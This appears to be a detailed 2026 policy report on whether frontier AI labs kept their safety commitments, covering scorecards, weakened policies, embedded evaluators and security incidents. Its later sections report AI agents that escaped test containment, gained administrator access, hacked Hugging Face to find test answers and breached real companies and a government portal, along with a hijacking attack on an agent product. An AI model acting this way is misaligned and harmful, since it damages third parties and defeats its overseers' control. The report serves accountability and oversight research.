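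IBM and Nvidia both sell security services, including some for detecting insider threats, but both scored zero because they had not clearly stated that they used such methods on their own models. At least one of them probably does, so the scores could greatly understate what companies actually do.

The authors reply that at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. This is true even without Palantir's default points, though Anthropic is then the only company that met the insider-threat indicator. The reply is convincing for the kind of disclosure these indicators required. A spy who reads that a lab has a programme to detect insiders learns almost nothing, because he would already have assumed it. Details of which behaviour triggers an alarm would be far more useful to him, but companies did not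 have to publish those to earn the point.

But the reply is about what companies could disclose, not what the silent ones do. How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on how often companies with good practices keep quiet. Suppose that 50 out of 100 labs have an insider-threat programme and 40 of those 50 never mention it. The 50 labs without a programme don't mention one either, so 90 labs are silent, and 40 of them (44%) have a programme. Learning that a lab is silent therefore lowers the probability that it has a programme only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

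Unlike weight security, a bounty works only if people know about it. In an invented example, 50 of 100 labs have a bounty and five of those don't publicise it. That leaves 55 silent labs, of which only five, or 9%, have a bounty. A zero for flaw reporting is therefore good evidence that a company had not done the work, while a zero for weight security is weak evidence.

This also suggests that a fairer way to score weight security would be to ask labs only for facts they could all safely publish, such as whether an outside auditor had tested their defences in the past year. Labs would then have less excuse for not answering. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that, under future commitments, each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it had done about each promise and whether it had changed anything as a result. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already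 matches its commitments to its actions, but note that the page does not prove the actions were sufficient.

### A panel's grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers a different group of companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, from summer 2026, compares nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent the companies a survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu) replied.

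The graders were seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each graded the areas that matched their expertise, on a scale from A+ to F. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. (The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text, but OpenAI's average of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for that grade.) Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

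None of these grades covers the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute explains that it cannot assess practices such as spending on cybersecurity to protect weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A lab could be excellent at testing whether its model can hack a bank and still guard its weights poorly.

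The experts came closest to assessing weight security when they graded the labs' safety frameworks. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The experts gave Google DeepMind credit for linking its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels. Its framework recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. But Google DeepMind specifies that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures RAND listed for each level, so it can choose its own measures and judge whether they reach the goal. The experts were also grading a published policy and had no way to inspect the computers it applies to.

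### What the grade for information sharing covers

Anthropic's best grade from the Future of Life Institute was a B+ for information sharing, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and Meta a D+. These grades do not measure how readily the labs warn each other about attacks. Most of the institute's ten indicators in this area concern other kinds of openness, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. A company can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, neither of which helps another lab keep out an intruder.

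Only one of the ten indicators deals with reporting serious incidents and sharing information about threats. The experts could give it as much or as little weight as they liked, and the institute published no separate grade for it. The evidence it collected is more useful than the grade:

- Anthropic describes how it identifies serious incidents, assembles a response team and reports to the authorities within legal deadlines.
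- OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. It does publish regular reports on people who misuse its models.
- Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.
- Meta undertakes to give authorities summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "as appropriate".
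- The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

The three Chinese companies must by law report certain unlawful AI-generated content, but the institute notes that these duties do not directly address catastrophic risks.

The institute wrote the same entry on information sharing between companies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The entry summarises the Frontier Model Forum's public statements and notes that they do not identify which firms had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered. The experts therefore had no way to tell a member that shared constantly from one that never did.

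### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Future of Life Institute also checked which companies had kept the main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework. Seven of the nine companies it checked had signed, and five of those had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral still had not done so sixteen months after the deadline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed.

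The evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks is weaker. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own answer to the survey, so a company that judged itself more strictly could look worse than a rival that had done less.

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments was a poor predictor of its overall grade. Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, scored higher than xAI, which did. DeepSeek, another non-signatory, scored higher than Mistral, which came last despite signing both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. This proves little with only nine companies, and all four of these had low grades. But the institute counts signing in a company's favour, which makes it more striking that the signatories did not score clearly higher.

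### Where the two scorecards agree

The next table compares the six forum members' results. The 2024 columns come from Wang and colleagues, and the 2026 columns come from the Future of Life Institute, which graded Google DeepMind instead of Google and did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

| Company | Overall, 2024 | Weight security, 2024 | Flaw reporting, 2024 | Information sharing, 2024 | Overall, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
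|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | C | C+ | B- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | C | C | B- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | – | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | D+ | C- | D+ |

Both scorecards rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, and both found that companies disclose very little about how they protect model weights. They differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. In 2024 those two companies were one point apart out of 30, so one different judgement could have tied them.

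The two scorecards used different standards, so the much harsher marks in 2026 do not show that the same companies' behaviour got worse. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting what they considered a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against the promise. The institute's experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks. A lab with a basic version of everything would do well on the first scorecard and poorly on the second.

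The agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both relied mainly on what the companies had published. If a lab overstated its security in a policy document, it could have misled both sets of scorers in the same way. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Scoring by disclosure also encourages companies to disclose, which is useful up to a point. Wang and colleagues cite research that found an older index of how technology companies treat their users' rights gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. But a lab could raise its score either by improving its defences and describing the result or by improving only the description. Anthropic might have gained its missing point for weight security by adding one sentence about who can reach the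 weights, without changing anyone's access.

Both scorecards barely cover containment. The first is based on the 2023 commitments, which did not include it. The institute's scorecard has an indicator for how companies monitor and control their models during internal use, and the experts gave no company better than a D+ in the area that includes it. Evidence collection ended about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect that attack.

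## Missed deadlines and rewritten promises

Both scorecards rated the companies on a single date, so neither could show whether a company had changed a promise before it came due. The companies' own policies have dates and version numbers, so reading them in order shows what each lab promised, when it was due, and what the policy said by then.

### The Seoul deadline

Each Seoul signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them among the twenty that eventually signed. Ten of the twelve had met the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Cohere, Naver, the Emirati company G42 and the American start-up Magic. Nvidia still had no framework in March 2025, and xAI had only a draft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before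 the summit, more than eight months after signing, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

Eight signatories had published nothing by the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as having failed to honour the commitment, and note that they include every Chinese signatory: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026. In the latest full count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one.

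Some of the eight failures matter more than others. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the deadline, though they still had not published a policy by the end of the year. IBM, Samsung and Inflection were not building the most capable models, so a policy on severe risks would have had little to apply to. Mistral and Zhipu compete much closer to the frontier and had the full nine months.

Besides publishing a framework, the signatories had agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR was describing common features, not auditing compliance, so a company might argue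 that its framework included the same elements in other words. On a strict reading, though, fewer than a third of the signatories had published what they promised.

### xAI's draft

xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, which left out every version of Grok then in use. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, and so gave itself a new deadline of 10 May. It missed that one too, released Grok 4 in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August, six months after the summit.

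The finished version is still tentative, describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk. METR found that it has provisions on weight security and halting deployment, but none on halting development. The draft had given xAI a document to point to in Paris when the company had made no commitments about the models it was selling.

### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards on models with more dangerous capabilities. It worked as intended on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but applied them as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that possibility.

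Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had published version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding insiders with access to the systems that process weights. If an engineer had used her ordinary access to copy the weights of Opus 4 that June, it would have shown a failure to meet the standard as written in April, but the May version did not cover such a case.

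In Anthropic's favor, it made the change publicly, and preventing theft by people whose jobs require access to the weights is one of the hardest problems in the field. But the timing is hard to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard the week before it first applied. Labs set standards in advance so that they can't choose more convenient ones after learning how hard they are to meet.

### Dropping the promise to pause

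Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, made a bigger change by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, arguing that if a careful lab stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that stopped loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated safety goals.

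Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried about a "frog-boiling effect," in which, without a fixed line, danger could rise gradually and never reach a point where the company had to stop. Zhang and colleagues concluded that requirements like these belong in law.

Anthropic's argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company first published the policy and already had strong competitors. By the time of the rewrite, keeping the promise had probably become more likely to require a real sacrifice. The rewrite is also in tension with the Seoul commitments. Signatories could change their approach if they did so openly and gave reasons, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic removed its own version of the strongest promise in the Seoul text.

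The company has since held back a model anyway, moving the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, said no incident had prompted it. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work on weight security is more concrete than any of the joint texts required.

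Outsiders have little way of checking Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors misled by the prospectus would have a legal remedy that the other Seoul signatories lack.

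### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Even if a promise is never rewritten, someone has to recognise when it comes due. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

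On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. If METR's suspicion was right, though, any duty tied to the threshold had begun nearly four months before Anthropic acknowledged meeting it. That possibility was raised only because reviewers had access to unpublished data.

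### Promises that depend on competitors

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reserved in advance the right to do what Anthropic did in February. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

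OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Some press coverage omitted these conditions. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian article drawing on Fortune, reported only that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model once a competitor had released a similar one.

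One such clause weakens a promise only modestly, but when several labs have one, each lab that relaxes its security can give the others grounds to do the same. Suppose that labs A, B and C all guard their weights at SL3, and that each may relax if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection. Lab D, which has no policy, releases one at SL2, and A relaxes to SL2 in response. D then improves to SL3, but B can now cite A as its reason to relax, and once B has done so, A can cite B as its reason to stay at SL2. None of the three labs has broken its policy, and the clauses don't require any of them to return to SL3.

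The trigger is also hard to observe. Anyone can test the filters on a competitor's public product, but a lab cannot see how well a competitor guards its weights, so it could relax because of a rumour or fail to notice that it had grounds to. Google DeepMind's condition has arguably been met from the start, since eight Seoul signatories published no framework and DeepSeek never signed. Tech Trenches had called an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every competitor did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept ...".

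The clauses have a reasonable purpose. If thieves can download an equally dangerous model for free, a lab that spends heavily on guarding its own model protects its business more than it protects the public. Stating the condition openly is also more candid than making an unconditional promise and rewriting it later. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have publicly invoked its clause.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

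The most ambitious promise about verification came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI capabilities, and Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies made these promises separately, not jointly, and neither promise seems to have come with a date.

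According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first choice of evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group, and said Anthropic would pay for the work itself. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should evaluate it.

The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question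 a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval before it publishes.

Withholding the architecture from outside evaluators may improve security as well as protect commercial interests. A thief needs the architecture to run stolen weights. Each evaluator with an employee's access is also another potential insider threat, so letting outsiders check a lab's defences slightly weakens them.

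METR's best-known report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), does not count towards the pledge. It came out on 5 November, but the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. The report does show how publication might work under similar terms. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers go faster. METR did tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing.

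### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
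|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
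| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models. Both sides intend a longer study in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors are well regarded and could find important faults. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but the assessors do not have it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

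OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and if the company refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their account.

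In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. By that measure OpenAI is doing reasonably well, since the Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator of its controls. These commitments overlap with Altman's pledge but are easier to meet, so OpenAI can report progress on them instead. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention the pledge.

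None of the four assessments covers how OpenAI protects its model weights. Apollo's comes closest to covering containment, because it will test, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. As thezvi objected, none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By early December, neither company's evaluators appear to have published findings under the September pledges. By then, Amodei had asked for a law requiring evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company.

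### Promises the labs kept

Labs have kept some promises besides publishing ten frameworks on time. OpenAI, for example, acted on its August 2024 testing agreement with the US government's AI safety institute. A year later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had used its early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

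The government's testers found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent. They combined these with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI, but a company is unlikely to invent a claim that a named government body hacked its product. The account does not establish that OpenAI handed over every major model on time.

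Anthropic finished one of its roadmap goals early. In February 2026 it committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. The goal was unusually well worded because it included a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have failed. But Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal concerns misuse rather than theft.

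### Sorting the cases

| Promise | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul framework: ten signatories | February 2025 | Published in time, some without the promised content | Kept, at least in form |
| Seoul framework: xAI | February 2025, then May 2025 | Draft in February, final version in August | Done late |
| Seoul framework: Nvidia | February 2025 | Published between March and December 2025 | Done late |
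| Seoul framework: eight others | February 2025 | Nothing by December 2025 | Never done, on the latest full count |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for dangerous models | When a model might need them | Applied to Opus 4 as a precaution | Kept |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against insiders | The same | Narrowed eight days before | Lowered before it applied |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | When safeguards fall short | Dropped in February 2026 | Lowered before it applied |
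| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | No known date | METR inside the company by October 2026 | Kept so far |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | No known date | Four narrow assessments agreed in November 2026 | Done in form only, so far |
| OpenAI: model access for government testers | Before and after release | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Kept in the known case |
| Anthropic: internal jailbreak-finding | January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 | Kept early |

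Two of these verdicts are open to argument. Anthropic never publicly said that its safeguards had fallen short, so the verdict "before it applied" relies on trusting the company that its duty to pause had not already arisen. "In form only" describes the access OpenAI gave its assessors, not their quality, and their reports may prove valuable.

The labs mostly kept their promises to provide something, such as a document, a test or a desk for an evaluator. The two promises that Anthropic weakened would have limited what it could do with its most valuable models. This pattern comes from a small and lopsided sample, however. Anthropic accounts for nearly half the rows because it made the most specific promises and dated its revisions, which makes its retreats easy to find. Google DeepMind has no row for weakened security partly because it called its security levels recommendations from the beginning,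 so falling short of them would not break a promise.

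## What security incidents show

A break-in counts against a joint promise only if the promise covered that kind of event and was in force at the time. It also matters when the lab found out and whom it told. Most of the known incidents broke no joint promise, because the labs had not yet made one that applied.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* noted that they did not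 tell law enforcement either. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did.

The breach came before the White House commitments of July 2023, so it broke no joint promise. It probably would not have broken one a year later either, because OpenAI had by then promised to protect unreleased weights, and the hacker took design details. The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 would have allowed OpenAI to describe the hacker's methods to its rivals, but would not have required it to.

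### No known theft of weights

No outside intruder is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's closed weights. The contractors who got a working key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use the model but did not take a copy of it.

This would be more reassuring if labs reliably noticed and announced intrusions. OpenAI chose not to announce the 2023 breach, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that detection is also difficult. In July, OpenAI's own agents had unauthorised internet access for eleven days before an alert led the company to stop them. A spy copying a file would try harder to avoid detection than those agents did. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, neither of the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed.

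Poor containment of AI agents can also make it easier to steal model weights, so a lab cannot treat containment and theft prevention as entirely separate jobs. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes how agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet. OpenAI did not report that anyone stole weights this way.

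### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents. It connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company that day, and told the public on 21 July. This was quick, but OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to prevent the break-in:

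- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and told the software's supplier about the flaw the next day.
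- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Teams at one company had failed to share information with each other, which should be much easier than sharing it with a competitor. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

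The public account became more complete over five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. On 28 July it added that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounted that the missed warnings became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI released its technical report.

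METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the weeks when OpenAI could most easily have prevented the break-in, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. OpenAI still disclosed far more than any joint promise required.

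### The Australian government portal

News of another intrusion took much longer to reach the people it affected. In June 2026 an AI agent got into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

The intrusion was a failure of containment, which no joint promise then covered. The delay in warning the victim broke no joint promise either, because the labs had never agreed on a deadline for such warnings. A government that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what the agent saw or repair the weakness it used. Prompt warning is therefore a separate duty from preventing intrusions, and a containment promise could omit it.

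### Four labs and one contractor

Models from four competing labs also broke into real organisations in a small number of test runs by Irregular, a security company. In these tests, a model tries to get into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Some test machines had internet access that the labs did not expect, and one fictional company shared its name with a real domain.

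Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

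OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that outside testers, including Irregular, had also found its models going beyond the intended boundaries. By then, the programmer Willison (2026) had created a tag on his blog to track accidental cyberattacks. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. According to reporting by The Information that Nolan summarised, Meta's model had found a weakness in an outside service, broken into the company that ran it and made unauthorised changes.

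Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Anthropic had already dated its first case to April when TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* suggested that Gemini's might be the earliest such escape.

| Lab | When it learned of the Irregular cases | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
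| OpenAI | By late July, according to Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | By late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal contacted it. The company told the newspaper that it had notified all three organisations and the federal authorities. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google thought a public announcement unnecessary because Gemini caused no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company.

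Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak, because companies with bug bounties invite people to look for weaknesses, and these companies had not invited Gemini to do so. Notifying the victims was still more urgent than notifying the public. But other labs and their contractors could also have learned from the case, and a private notice to three companies does not help them.

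### What the contractor disclosed

In early August, Irregular declined to answer when journalists asked whether any clients other than the known ones had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google was another affected client, and Irregular later said it had told all the relevant labs in late July.

Irregular published its findings later in August, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for about another month, so a reader could easily have concluded that no labs were involved beyond those that had already commented.

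The post gives no total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the disclosures were not "materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Counting this way may make sense for an engineer, since one repair can fix them all, but it makes less sense for the victims, because each suffered its own breach. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

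In fairness to Irregular, a contractor that announces a client's incident before the client has finished investigating may breach confidentiality and lose the client. The labs could solve this by agreeing in advance when a contractor may warn its other clients and what it may tell them. Irregular called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, including a framework for sharing transcripts of what models did.

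### Whether a warning would have helped

A shared contractor should make cooperation easier, since one warning can protect several labs. If Irregular had discovered the unexpected internet access after Anthropic's first incident in April, it could have disconnected the machines before Google's tests in May. But according to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the problem until late July, so they had no warning to share. Better monitoring would have helped more than a better information-sharing agreement.

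Irregular explains that the monitoring was hard because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly. The real break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These difficulties are real, but staff could have done an easier check by testing whether the machines could reach the internet before letting a model use them.

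Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, OpenAI had something to share in the spring. In late May, its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and it could have warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum under their information-sharing agreement. One of its agents had left the first note on the unauthorised message board on 12 May, which was, by coincidence, the date of the forum's brief recommending voluntary sharing for near misses.

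Anthropic's response in July suggests what an earlier warning might have achieved. The company found suspicious runs on the first day it looked, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had warned the forum's members on 31 May and Anthropic had reacted just as quickly, Anthropic would have found its April incident in early June, and Irregular could have fixed the machines for all its clients. The repair would have come too late for Google's incidents in May, but it would have prevented any incidents after it was made.

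This is probably optimistic. The July disclosure concerned a serious break-in at a well-known company, while a warning in May would have described odd behaviour that had not yet done much harm. That behaviour did not prompt OpenAI's own staff to stop the tests. OpenAI's agents also had to exploit software flaws to get out, whereas the models at Irregular had an open connection, so a narrow warning about the faulty software would not have helped Irregular's clients. A broader warning, advising labs to check whether any test agent had reached the internet, could have helped them.

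After the incidents, OpenAI reported the software flaws to the supplier, Irregular notified the labs, and Anthropic publicly encouraged others to carry out similar reviews. But no lab appears to have said that a warning about any of these cases came through the forum's agreement. Members may have exchanged warnings privately, so this does not prove that the agreement failed. The clearest example of one lab's information leading another to act is Anthropic's review, which followed a public announcement.

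### A gap in the promises

The incidents at Hugging Face, at the Australian portal and in Irregular's tests all happened before the labs signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Until then, no joint promise covered containment. The incidents are therefore good evidence that the labs had left something important out of their promises, but not that the labs break their promises.

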